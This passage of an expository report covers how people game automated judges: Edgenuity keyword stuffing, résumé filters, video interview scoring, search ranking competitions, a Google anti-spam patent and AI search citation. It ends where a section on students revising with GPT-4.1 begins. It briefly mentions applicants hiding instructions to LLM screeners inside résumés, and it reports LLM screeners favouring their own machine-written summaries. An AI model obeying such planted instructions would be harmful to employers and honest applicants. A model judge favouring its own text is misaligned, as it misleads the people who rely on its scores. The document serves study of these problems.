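Lazare Simmons got perfect scores on the Edgenuity platform by adding loose keywords to his answers. The automatic score was the grade unless a teacher changed it. Monica Chin reported the case for The Verge in an article that Low (2020) reprinted in *Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade*. Simmons's mother, Dana, a history professor, watched him complete more assignments, looked at the correct answers that the platform revealed at the end, and guessed that it was scanning for keywords.

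The company's help page confirmed this. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the rule for some questions, under which an answer scored 0% if it had none of the expected keywords and 100% if it had at least one. Other questions gave partial credit based on the number of keywords. Under the first rule, adding words can raise the score but never lower it. If each added word has a one-in-four chance of being on the list, independently of the others, seven words give an 87% chance of full marks.

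Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) prints one of the student's answers. It has two sentences about Constantinople's position between two seas and on many trade routes, followed by "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa". The two sentences are a reasonable answer, so a teacher might also have given them a good mark, and they may already have contained a keyword. The student's mother, Dana Simmons, wrote that he had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". Nobody regraded his answers, so we don't know how much the software's marks differed from those a teacher would have given.

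Other students had found simpler methods. Two from different high schools told Chin that they often pasted the question into the answer box because the question was likely to contain the keywords. One of them had done this for a whole semester and received full credit almost every time. Another student had submitted batches of related words only when "completely clueless", which fits the finding that students game when they are stuck. A fourth could find the exact keywords or sample answers online for most questions, and used just three keywords in each answer so that the score wouldn't look suspiciously perfect. He said he would have failed Algebra 2 without the trick. Once a method like this is online, students can learn it without querying the scorer.

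Chin spoke to eight students, so we can't tell from the article how common any of this was. A developer familiar with the platform estimated that short answers made up less than 5% of the course content. But short answers may not have been the only weakness. According to Curmudgucation, Slate found that students could do well on Edgenuity's tests by retaking them, because most of the questions came up again.

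Edgenuity did not answer The Verge's questions. It told the radio programme Here & Now, in a statement Curmudgucation quotes, that the algorithm was meant to give teachers guidance, not to "supplant" their grading. Teachers could override its scores, and the algebra student had heard of people getting caught, but most of the students Chin interviewed had never seen a teacher change a grade. Keyword matching is cheap and fast, and might be good enough as a first pass for a teacher who reads the answers. If no teacher reads them, calling the score guidance makes no practical difference to the student.

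Dana Simmons also worried about fairness. She said her son was getting top marks because his parents had graduate degrees and an interest in technology, and that otherwise he would still be getting Fs.

### When trying again leads back to the work

The easiest way for students to raise a score was to reread the text when using Summary Street, and to add a list of words when using Edgenuity. The four trainees whose drafts researchers traced in the ETIPS scorer found no reliable method, and some of their class gave up on the scorer. Whether students learn the subject seems to depend heavily on whether honest work is the quickest response to the feedback, and less on whether the scorer has blind spots, provided that students don't know about them.

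Low stakes don't remove the temptation to game a scorer. The ETIPS scores didn't count, yet two-thirds of the trainees who were asked about the scorer's influence had tried to beat it. Stacy attributed this to competitiveness. The low stakes did limit the damage, because the instructor marked the final answers and trainees could safely ignore a bad prediction. On Edgenuity, by contrast, a student who ignored the keywords could lose marks for a good answer.

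Stacy suggested that the scorer should give hints about missing information, such as "What about demographics?" An LLM judge can do this for any draft, which the fixed advice in MY Access! could not. Such a question sends the writer back to the case. But if the model rewrites a paragraph instead, the rewrite works like the last hint in a Cognitive Tutor, and the student can accept the improvement without learning how to make it. Any reader would then find the final essay better, so only a later essay written without help could reveal the problem.

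The design of the exercises matters too. Baker's group compared lessons in a maths tutor on 79 features and found that a cluster of them predicted a considerable part of the variation in gaming. LearnLab's project summary *Baker* reports that students gamed more when the problems lacked the extra text that designers add to make them interesting.

Baker writes that students told to stop gaming the tutor do stop in a laboratory, but in real lessons they typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away. Later versions of the tutors detected gaming and responded to it, in some cases with extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. These systems reduced gaming, and in one study they also improved the gamers' learning. The trials covered only about a week of lessons, and Baker, Walonoski and colleagues thought it quite possible that students would eventually find ways around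 these measures too.

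## How do job applicants and workers adapt to automated assessment?

Students using the programs in the last section could usually try again within minutes. A job applicant sends a résumé and waits days or weeks for a rejection without reasons, or gets no answer at all. Recruiters so often fail to reply, even after an interview, that the Canadian government was taking legal action over it, according to Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025).

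Each job application goes to a different employer, with different competitors and perhaps a different filter, so an applicant can't change only the résumé and hold everything else constant. Suppose someone gets interviews from 5% of applications and writes a new résumé that would double that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, they would need to send about 430 applications with each version.

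Applicants therefore have to rely on indirect clues. In the forum thread *Strategies applying through Taleo and other applicant tracking systems*, one job seeker cites rejections that arrived very soon after an application, often outside business hours, as a sign that no person had read it. Lazare Simmons's mother correctly drew the same conclusion from an instant grade on Edgenuity. The clue is weaker in hiring because a quick rejection may result from a yes-or-no question about work permits, in which case the applicant learns nothing about how the software treats the résumé.

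### Practising on a substitute

Applicants who can't query the employer's judge can query a substitute. *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer* (Assaf, 2020) describes sites such as Jobscan, which compare a résumé with data on various applicant tracking systems, the software that employers use to store and sort applications. These sites list missing keywords, and the applicant adds them and checks again. Forums and coaches pool the experience of many applicants. Applicants can also give a chatbot a job advertisement and a résumé, ask for a score, and revise until the score goes up.

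These substitutes get around the query budget, but raising a substitute's score is only useful if it also raises the score from the employer's judge. If the effects of edits on the two judges correlate at 0.4, an edit that raises the substitute's score by one standard deviation will raise the employer's by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. Applicants can rarely find out what that correlation is.

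The way a résumé presents the same qualifications can change how a language model ranks applicants. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with layout errors typical of file conversion. Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the study compared the scores of pairs of candidates. Presenting both candidates in a different way changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. A fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so some of these changes did no harm.

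Guessing which model an employer uses isn't enough, because the scores also depend on the prompt, as in essay grading. Llama 3.1 scored the stronger candidate higher in 62% of pairs with a plain prompt and in 78% when the prompt used the model's own chat format.

### The claim that software rejects 75% of résumés

With so little feedback, a false belief about hiring software can last for years. Career advisers often say that applicant tracking systems reject 75% of résumés before a person sees them. Assaf heard a speaker say this and looked for the source. The speaker had cited a résumé-writing company, which cited a Forbes article, which gave no source. Two other articles credited a study by Preptel, a company that sold help with getting past the filters. Preptel had closed in August 2013, and Assaf never found the study.

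CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems* gives an early version of the 75% claim, crediting Preptel with the finding that the systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview". That could mean that the software rejects three-quarters of applicants, or that it cuts each applicant's chances by three-quarters. In Preptel's own publicity in March 2012, its founder gave the average applicant a 4% to 5% chance of a "hit", according to RecruitingDaily's *How to Beat the Automated Resume Screening System and Get Hired* (2012).

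Later versions of the claim dropped the ambiguity and then the source. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) told a reader that the "75% rejection rate" probably came from a Preptel study, and passed on four of Preptel's tips. *Resume Tips for Applicant Tracking Systems*, from the staffing firm Snelling, credits the figure to CIO and doesn't mention Preptel. *Beating the Bots*, a University of Ottawa careers page on the Telfer Knowledge Hub, introduces the figure only with "it is estimated".

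Recent evidence points against the unsourced 75% figure for automatic rejections. In *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*, Williams (2025) reports that Enhancv, a company that sells career tools, interviewed 25 American recruiters who together used more than ten systems. Of the recruiters, 92% said their software did not automatically reject résumés for content or formatting. For the other 8%, according to GeekWire, the triggers for rejection were a missing licence, the wrong location, no right to work, or a very low match score. That 8% is only two people, so even if the recruiters had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

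The interviews also leave open how much the software's ranking matters. Enhancv's co-founder says in *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered* (2026) that software ranks and sorts applicants while people make the decisions. College Recruiter (2026) replies that applicants ranked too low for anyone to read have effectively been rejected. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top ten, the software has in effect turned down 99% of them, even though it rejected no one automatically. The 75% figure has no known basis, but applicants may still be right to worry about the ranking.

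An applicant can't test the claim, because a rejection looks the same whether a program screened the résumé, a recruiter read it, or neither did. Assaf adds that résumé writers profit from repeating the claim, and that applicants find it less painful to blame a computer than to accept that they were underqualified.

Some of the advice that came with the claim was sound. The research firm Bersin & Associates wrote an ideal résumé for a clinical scientist's job and submitted it to Taleo, a leading applicant tracking system. As CIO reports, the software left out one of the candidate's jobs because the date came before the employer's name, missed several degrees, and rated the match at 43%. Moving the date would have raised the score without making the candidate better qualified. By the definition used here, this is a judge gap, even though moving the date would have made the score more accurate.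 But such advice goes out of date when the software improves, and applicants who don't see their scores won't notice.

### Writing for ChatGPT or for a person

People also have beliefs about what an AI judge rewards before they get any feedback from one. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs each. They told 105 participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Everyone knew that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and each caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions on a nine-point scale.

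| | Told that ChatGPT would judge | Told that a person would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from the students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People writing captions for ChatGPT wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often, which the researchers treat as a sign of outside tools. With length held constant, their captions scored 0.121 to 0.205 standard deviations lower, depending on who graded them and how. Pasting doesn't explain the lower scores, since captions with pasted text tended to get higher grades.

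Adjusting for caption length may remove part of what the ChatGPT group did well, because the choice of judge affected how much people wrote and a longer caption can be a better description. Without the adjustment, ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a person, while the students slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT.

Participants had no chance to learn from feedback, so the experiment measures what they already believed or felt. The instructions and screenshots show a reminder of who would judge the captions but no scores between rounds, and bonuses depended on a ranking against other participants. If people wrote more for ChatGPT because they expected software to reward length more than people would, they were wrong. An extra 100 characters raised the grades students gave by about one point and the grades ChatGPT gave by only half a point. Seeing scores after each round might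 have corrected the mistake.

Another possible reason is that people care more about impressing a person. Participants rated how happy a high score from their judge made them, and the average was 4.41 out of 5 for those with a human judge and 4.09 for those with ChatGPT.

### Appearing more analytical

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found across 12 studies with 13,342 people in total that people present themselves as more analytical to an AI because they expect it to value analysis over intuition. In one study, people described how they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average for analytical thinking was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI, so the increase was more than twice as large for the AI as for the human.

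The effect was small but also appeared when people had something at stake. Freelancers on Upwork who applied for an event-planning job rated themselves as more analytical for an AI assessor (4.41 out of 7) than for a human one (4.02), although the researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement. In a randomised study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes to qualify for a research pool, and they also ranked the analytical ones higher when the assessor was an algorithm.

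Participants learned none of this from the assessor's scores. In a further study, the researchers asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then described themselves much as others did to a human assessor, which suggests that the expectations caused the effect and that people didn't hold them very firmly.

The belief that AI gives more weight to analytical thinking can change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues considered a hypothetical employer who selects everyone scoring above 6 for analytical thinking. This employer would have selected 27% of participants if an AI assessed them but not if a person did, assuming the employer took people's descriptions of themselves at face value. If the AI actually gives more weight to something else, such as warmth in a care worker, an applicant who emphasizes analytical thinking could be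 rejected for doing so.

Applicants adjusted less to AI assessment when told that a person makes the final decision, but they still adjusted. Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require employers to disclose AI assessment, so more applicants will know when to adjust, though not necessarily in which direction.

### Glasses, bookshelves and German in video interviews

Some employers ask applicants to record answers to set questions, and software scores the recordings. To learn about two of these systems, MyInterview and Curious Thing, journalists at MIT Technology Review set up a job on each and chose the qualities they wanted, as an employer would. One of the journalists, Hilke Schellmann, then applied.

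Schellmann scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competence on Curious Thing, then got a 6 after reading aloud from the German Wikipedia page on psychometrics and another 6 when repeating the test the same way, Gizmodo reports. MyInterview rated a German-language interview at 73%. Answering in German wouldn't help an applicant, but a 6 for English in an interview that contained no English shows that the score partly measured something other than English competence.

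Applicants could exploit other irrelevant changes more easily. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, which estimates personality from video, and found that putting on glasses could change the result. The background could also change it, as the title of Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* suggests. An applicant could discover this in a few tries, but only by seeing the scores rather than a single rejection. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine* lets anyone try this on a demonstration tool by changing the lighting, adding glasses or applying a filter.

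Applicants can't choose everything that affects these scores. Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025), in *Behind the Screens*, generated versions of applicants with different protected attributes, such as gender, ethnicity or age, and found significant disparities in a personality model's ratings. By contrast, *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* (2026) reports that backgrounds signalling a personal or protected status were very rare and unrelated to interviewees' ratings. This doesn't contradict the Retorio test, since a bookshelf need not signal any such status, but it suggests that backgrounds may matter less in practice than in a staged comparison.

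Developers can keep visual details such as glasses from affecting video interview scores by scoring only the applicant's words, though rehearsed phrases might still affect them. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues developed models of this kind for the interview company HireVue. The models' scores correlated at .66 on average with the human ratings they were meant to match, and at .24 with measures of job performance.

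Coaches teach applicants how to prepare for automated interviews. In PARWCC's *What coaches need to know about AI asynchronous interviews*, a career coach describes researching the platforms, booking demonstrations and questioning recruiters who used the software, because clients wanted to know how to score well. A demonstration may show a coach more of the system than any applicant sees. Some of the resulting advice is ordinary good preparation, such as explaining clearly what you would bring to the job.

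There is less evidence on how much practice raises an automated interview score. Liff and colleagues report an average correlation of .72 between scores from repeated interviews. Candidates therefore kept roughly the same order, but we can't tell from the correlation whether everyone improved. With that much variation between attempts, an applicant who took the interview twice and kept the better score would gain about 0.3 standard deviations on average from luck alone.

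Practice effects are better documented for ordinary selection tests. Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, studied 7,031 applicants who took written tests and 2,060 who took performance tests. On several of the tests, White applicants improved more on retesting than Black or Hispanic applicants did. If automated interviews work the same way, letting everyone retake them could still change who gets hired.

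### When a chatbot writes the résumé

An applicant can also exploit an LLM screener without learning anything about it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. They had several language models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents, then asked each model to choose the stronger of its own summary and the human one.

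The bias is the share of choices in which the model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the human one. After controlling for length, style and content, the researchers found a bias of between 67% and 82% for the five larger models. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it would pick its own summary over an equally good human one about 91 times out of 100.

Statistical controls can miss real differences in quality, so 18 people also judged a sample of the pairs. The three models in this test still consistently chose their own summaries where these judges preferred the original. Asking the models to polish an existing summary instead of writing a new one generally reduced the bias but did not remove it.

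In a simulated hiring process for 24 occupations, a screening model chose four finalists from five human-written résumés and five with summaries the model had written. Candidates with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

Applicants may not need to use the same model as the employer. When GPT-4o chose between two machine-written summaries, it preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Part of the bias may therefore be a general preference for chatbot writing, in which case help from any leading chatbot could raise an applicant's score. The effect on a whole résumé today may be smaller, because these results come from models of GPT-4o's generation that read only the summaries, without a job description.

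The more recent results from Chen and Xiao confirm that AI polish can affect rankings, but they don't show that it helps applicants. In the one model they give a breakdown for, polish changed 40.4% of comparisons, more than padding (25.2%) but less than layout errors (47.2%). Both candidates in each pair had the same treatment, so the experiment can't show what one applicant gains by polishing when the other doesn't.

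Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias. In the first, they instructed the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they combined the main model's vote with those of two much smaller models that had little bias.

| Screener | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
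| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote looks more effective, but its lower bias is not enough to show that the panel chooses better candidates. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would also have halved the bias, because the tosses would outvote the main model a quarter of the time. For GPT-4o, that would bring the bias down to 41%.

Some applicants go further and hide instructions to the screening model in their résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examines this practice.

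Software can also improve an application for human readers. Wiles and colleagues (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that algorithmic writing assistance made résumés better written and increased hiring. But in a 2024 study cited by Almog and colleagues, people evaluating applications to a non-governmental organisation marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT. Help from software could therefore get an applicant past an LLM screener but count against them with the recruiter.

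## How do website owners learn what search engines reward?

Website owners get far more feedback than job applicants do. Anyone can type a query into a search engine, see where a page ranks, and check again the next day. The results also rank and link to competitors' pages, so owners can learn from other people's attempts as well as their own.

Changing a website to raise its rank is called search engine optimisation, or SEO. Some SEO improves the page, for example by answering the searcher's question more directly, but some is gaming, such as keyword stuffing, which means repeating the words people search for until the software rates the page as relevant. Many owners pay for a rank tracker, a service that runs searches automatically and records the results.

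A rank shows the order of the pages but not the distance between them, so an edit that brings a ninth-placed page most of the way to eighth seems to have no effect. The owner of the top page learns even less from a successful edit, because that page can't rise any further.

### Testing one change at a time

If a page rises in the search results after its owner adds a popular search phrase to the title, the edit may have helped, but competing pages may also have dropped, or the search engine may have changed its formula.

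Search results change a great deal even when a website's owner does nothing. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated a set of Google searches and found that, on average, only 35.7% of the pages a search returned in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. Google completed three core updates, which are broad changes to its ranking, and two spam updates during the study. Google doesn't announce every change. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Ranking Volatility Rumbles On June 25 & 26* (2025) described an apparent reshuffle of the results, although Google had confirmed no update since March.

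An owner with many similar pages can allow for this by editing only some of them. For example, a shop might change the titles of 20 product pages, chosen at random, and leave another 20 alone. If the edited pages rise by an average of 2 places and the others by 1.5, the new titles account for only half a place. Even that half place may be luck. If a page's rank typically shifts by three places a month for unrelated reasons, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 3 × √(2/20), or about 0.95 places. An owner with a single page can't make this comparison.

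Owners also want to know how many visitors a competitor's page gets, but they can see only estimates. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026) compared two commercial services' estimates for a new section of an American telecommunications company's website. In the section's first month, the estimates differed by a factor of 7.5 to 27. The services agreed much better on order: across 12 sections of the site, they agreed on which section had more visitors in 60 of 66 pairs. An owner can probably use such estimates to find a successful competitor to copy, but not to measure the effect of a small edit.

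### Copying whoever ranks first

Copying avoids many of the problems of testing, since the owner doesn't need to know why the top page ranks first. To study copying under controlled conditions, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues organised a ranking competition among 52 students at the Technion in Israel (*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, 2017). They chose 31 search queries, mostly commercial ones such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet", and assigned three to each student. Five students competed for each query, except one, which had six.

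In each of the competition's eight rounds, students submitted a plain-text document of up to 150 words for each of their queries, and a program ranked the documents. From the second round on, students saw the previous round's ranking and their competitors' documents before revising their own. They did not know the ranking formula, which combined 25 features. High ranks earned extra credit towards the exam. After many students made few changes in the early rounds, the researchers increased the reward for first place.

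The lead changed hands often. Only two students never won a match, no one won more than 11 of a possible 24, and most students held first place for at most three rounds in a row. Raifer and colleagues examined documents that had lost at least four consecutive rounds before winning. These documents gradually became more like the previous winners on features such as the share of query words they contained, whether they had started with higher or lower values.

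That analysis includes only losers who eventually won, so it doesn't measure how common copying was among the rest. A winning document is also likely to resemble earlier winners on the features the program rewards, even if its author copied nothing. But the researchers also trained a model to predict which of the previous round's losers would win next. It used only the changes authors had made and their documents' similarity to the last winner, with no information about the ranking formula. Its results imply that it picked the right document about three times in four, compared with about one in four for a random guess.

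Raifer and colleagues also show why copying makes sense for someone who doesn't know the formula. Suppose documents differ in only one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rises to a single peak and then falls. A document at 0.6 wins, while documents at 0.2 and 0.9 lose. The peak can't be at 0.2 or below, because the score would then fall from 0.2 onwards and 0.2 would beat 0.6. By the same reasoning, it can't be at 0.9 or above. The author at 0.2 can therefore gain only by moving up, towards the winner. If every edit takes some effort, the safest choice is the smallest move that could reach the peak, while the winner should change nothing. The students didn't know that the competition's formula did not have a single peak.

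A full ranking also gives an author more information than their own document's rank. Five documents can be ranked in 120 orders, so one round can reveal up to 6.9 bits, compared with up to 2.3 bits for a single document's rank. The author can learn from all five documents but has to write only one. But the top-ranked document combines many features, and an author who copies it can't tell which ones helped it rank first.

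Later competitions produced similar behaviour. In *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), students tried to rank highly for several queries with one document, and they still tended to copy from past winners. The paper also shows that such a contest may have no equilibrium (a point at which no one gains by making another change), so the edits could continue indefinitely.

There is less evidence from the real web. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) looked for the same pattern in past versions of real web pages, but without direct evidence that the pages' owners were trying to rank for the queries it used. The competitions may overstate how freely owners copy, because the students were allowed to copy parts of one another's work as long as they did not submit a complete duplicate.

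### What the competition did to the documents

Relevance generally declined as the competition went on. Five outside annotators judged whether each document met the need behind its query. Many documents still satisfied three of the five in later rounds, but far fewer satisfied four or all five. Raifer and colleagues attribute the decline to search engine optimisation.

The rules may explain part of the decline. The researchers gave students a relevant example for each query, and many students submitted it almost unchanged in the first two rounds. From the second round on, the program rewarded documents that differed from the example. After that round, students began adding noise and irrelevant information, so they were partly doing what the new rule encouraged.

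Keyword stuffing followed the rewards more closely. It mostly declined until the researchers raised the reward for first place in the fifth round, then gradually increased. If at least four of the five annotators considered a document stuffed, the program gave it a 50% chance of swapping places with the document below. But a student who expected to gain more than one place from extra keywords could still come out ahead.

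### Language models as authors and rankers

Researchers have since entered software in these competitions. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) mixed automatically revised documents with those of students, who did not know that some of their competitors were artificial. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) entered bots against students, prompting language models to revise the bots' documents for an undisclosed ranking formula. Its tests used two ranking programs, including one based on E5, a neural network that compares the meanings of texts.

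*RLRF* (2025) describes language models prompted with a few examples as roughly equal to human authors over a single round. It then trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of edits that earned good ranks. The trained models learned from rankings in a simulated competition, where a program can try far more edits than a student can make in eight rounds, and they outperformed the prompted models.

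*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites examples of copying in competitions among people, between people and software agents, and among agents alone. It warns that copying makes documents more alike and leaves searchers with less variety. It also cites evidence that rankers based on language models favour text written by language models. If so, a website owner could benefit from having a chatbot rewrite a page, much as a job applicant can with a résumé, without studying the rankings.

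### A patent for misleading rank changes

In 2012 Google received a patent, *Ranking documents*, for a system that makes the effect of an edit hard to read. With an ordinary ranking program, a spammer who adds links to a page learns the result as soon as the engine publishes a new rank. The patented system delays or distorts that result and then uses the spammer's reaction as evidence. It works as follows:

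1. The system records the page's old rank, for example 0.60 on a scale where higher is better.
2. It detects a change, such as new links to the page, and calculates a target rank, for example 0.66.
3. It selects a "rank transition function", a formula for how the page will move from the old rank to the target. The choice can be random, and one formula can apply to a whole site.
4. It publishes a series of temporary ranks over days or weeks.
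5. It compares those ranks with any further changes to the page or its links.
6. If the changes look like reactions to the temporary ranks, it lowers the page's rank. If the evidence is weaker, it can add random noise or make the swings larger, and see what the owner does next.

The patent gives two example formulas. In the first, the published rank P moves towards the target R like a weight on a spring with a damper:

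P″ = k₁(R − P) − k₂P′.

Here P′ is how fast the rank is changing, P″ is how fast P′ is changing, and the constants k₁ and k₂ set the speed and the damping. The page takes about 70 days to rise to its target.

The second formula makes the page fall first. A hidden value y follows the spring equation, and the engine publishes

P = y − k₃y′.

Soon after the edit, y has barely risen but is already gaining speed, so the subtracted term is larger than the gain and the published rank drops. As y slows near the target, the term shrinks to zero. The patent describes a transition of about 70 days, with the rank falling for about the first 20. The next table shows both formulas for a page moving from 0.60 to 0.66, using constants chosen to give roughly that timing (k₁ = 0.01, k₂ = 0.2 and k₃ = 20, with time in days).

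| Days after the edit | Ordinary ranking | Slow rise | Fall, then rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.660 | 0.616 | 0.572 |
| 20 | 0.660 | 0.636 | 0.603 |
| 40 | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.646 |
| 70 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

An owner who checks on day 10 under the last formula will conclude that a useful edit did harm. Undoing the edit removes the long-term gain and also counts as a sign of manipulation. With the slow rise, an impatient owner may add more links or keywords, which the system can also detect.

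Someone who knows about the delay can wait it out, but at 70 days per test, they can test a page only about five times a year. The method could also mistake honest owners for spammers. A shop owner who redesigns a page, sees its ranking drop and restores the old version is doing what the patent describes spammers doing. The method checks for repeated reactions over time, which should reduce such mistakes but may not eliminate them.

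A patent doesn't prove that Google used the system. A writer in Search Engine Journal claims that every SEO professional has experienced a rank transition. But a competitor's improvement or an ordinary update could also make a page fall after an edit and recover later, so an owner can't identify the cause from the rank alone.

### Wrong results for rank trackers

Google has recently made ranks harder to collect. In 2025 it stopped letting users load 100 results on one page. According to Search Engine Land, this made gathering the same data ten times as expensive for many trackers. In July 2026 Google began testing links that hide a result's address until someone clicks them, according to Practical Ecommerce.

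Since September 2026, trackers have also received normal-looking pages with the wrong results. The tracking company Nozzle documented this in *Poisoned Google SERPs* (2026), using 29.9 million results pages. In one example, a search for "white label local seo" returned companies that sell SEO services. Three days later, the same search gave the tracker results for a Jackson Hole steakhouse and a directory of county health departments.

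Nozzle counts a page of results as wrong if fewer than half of its usual sites appear anywhere in the results. By that measure, 22.6% of the searches it could judge since September 13 had a wrong first or second page, up from 0.28% before. The share peaked at 43.5% on September 30. A client's own site was missing from the top ten in 60.8% of the affected results, compared with 2.7% before. In 67.9% of cases, the usual sites returned within three days.

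Other companies have seen the same problem. Ahrefs' *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026) puts the affected share at 5% to 20%, depending on who supplies the data. Goodwin's *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools* (2026) reports that Semrush, another large tracking company, is also affected.

Google had not commented publicly on the swapped results by October 19, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*. Schwartz (2026), in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*, assumes that Google is trying to stop AI bots and SerpApi, a company that sells data from search results, so website owners may not be the target. But an owner who relies on a tracker may see a page vanish from its results just after an edit and undo a good change. Checking the result by hand, or waiting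 a few days, would often reveal the mistake.

Google's figures can mislead as well. Search Console, its free service for site owners, reports a page's average position in search results. In *GSC Average Position Dropped On Nov. 28*, Haynes (2026) noticed that this average suddenly worsened while clicks did not fall, and considers automated scrapers the likely cause. Scrapers could worsen the average by loading results that few people reach. If a page appears 900 times in fifth place for human searchers and 100 times in 65th place for bots, its average position is 11, although every human searcher saw it in fifth place.

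### Do search engines keep up?

Google has changed its ranking repeatedly. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) describes Panda, from 2011, as Google's first major publicly announced update. RankBrain added machine learning in 2015, and Google later added BERT, a language model it released in 2018. Each change can make old tricks less useful, but website owners can study the new results and look for new ones.

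*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* found that the three core updates and two spam updates during the study had no large effect on the average quality of the sites Google returned, even though most individual results changed. Some kinds of searches may have improved without changing the average much. The measure also covers whole sites, so it could miss a poor product review that a reputable site published mainly to rank well. Steady quality might mean that the updates did nothing, or that they did just enough to offset new spam.

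Students in the ranking competitions could change only their own words, so the competitions can't capture other forms of spam. *GEOHunter* (2026) lists earlier studies of link-spam networks, hijacked websites and private blog networks, in which one operator runs many sites to promote others.

### Getting cited by AI search

AI search engines and chatbots answer a question directly and may cite only a few pages. Trying to appear in those answers is known as generative engine optimisation, or GEO. *GEOHunter*, which maps one GEO network, notes that search spam has to persuade a person who visits the page, while text written for an AI engine can influence an answer without anyone reading the original.

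The original 2024 study of generative engine optimization (GEO) found that several kinds of edits could make a page more visible in controlled settings, according to *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026). But *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) explains that the study rewrote pages that were already among the sources given to the engine. A real engine has to find the page first. It turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves some pages and then writes an answer, and a page can fail at any of these steps. The owner sees only the answer, so they can't tell which step went wrong.

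A more recent benchmark, also described in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that most GEO methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional SEO still worked. However, the same paper found that the pages AI engines retrieve don't closely match classic search rankings, so an owner can't simply use a page's Google rank to predict its citations.

The engines also differ from one another, so an owner who learns what one engine cites may have learned little about the others. A study cited in *From Prompt to Recommendation* gave four AI engines the same prompts and found extremely little overlap in the sources they cited. Pagadala examined one vendor's records of AI answers about large American companies in October 2026. Video and community sites received a median of 21% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, but between 0.6% and 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini.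 Only one of the four predictions that Pagadala wrote down before collecting the data held fully.

A citation is also a much noisier signal than a rank. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a small change in wording can change which sources the engine cites. If an engine cites a page in 10% of its answers and an edit doubles that to 20%, the owner needs about 200 answers before the edit and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Software can collect 400 answers far more easily than a job applicant can send 400 applications. But the owner must guess which questions real users ask, and the engine or the competing pages may change between the two sets of answers.

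These engines also usually don't show lower rankings, so the owner of an uncited page can't tell how close it came, and small improvements are hard to notice. Owners can still copy the pages that an engine does cite, but some of those pages may be cited because of their reputation. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) notes that large, well-known brands tend to be cited whatever they do. A small company could therefore imitate a famous competitor's page and still not be cited, because it lacks the competitor's reputation.

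## What happens when people optimise their work against an LLM judge?

The owner of a web page that an AI search engine doesn't cite learns almost nothing about why, while a writer who asks a chatbot to grade a draft gets a mark, reasons for it and often a list of suggested changes, and can ask again a minute later. To test how this feedback affects people's work, researchers could have people query an LLM judge many times for a score that matters to them, then have independent assessors grade their first and last drafts. No one seems to have published such an experiment, so the existing evidence is indirect, and in most of it a language model revises the work instead of a person.

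### Students revising with GPT-4.1

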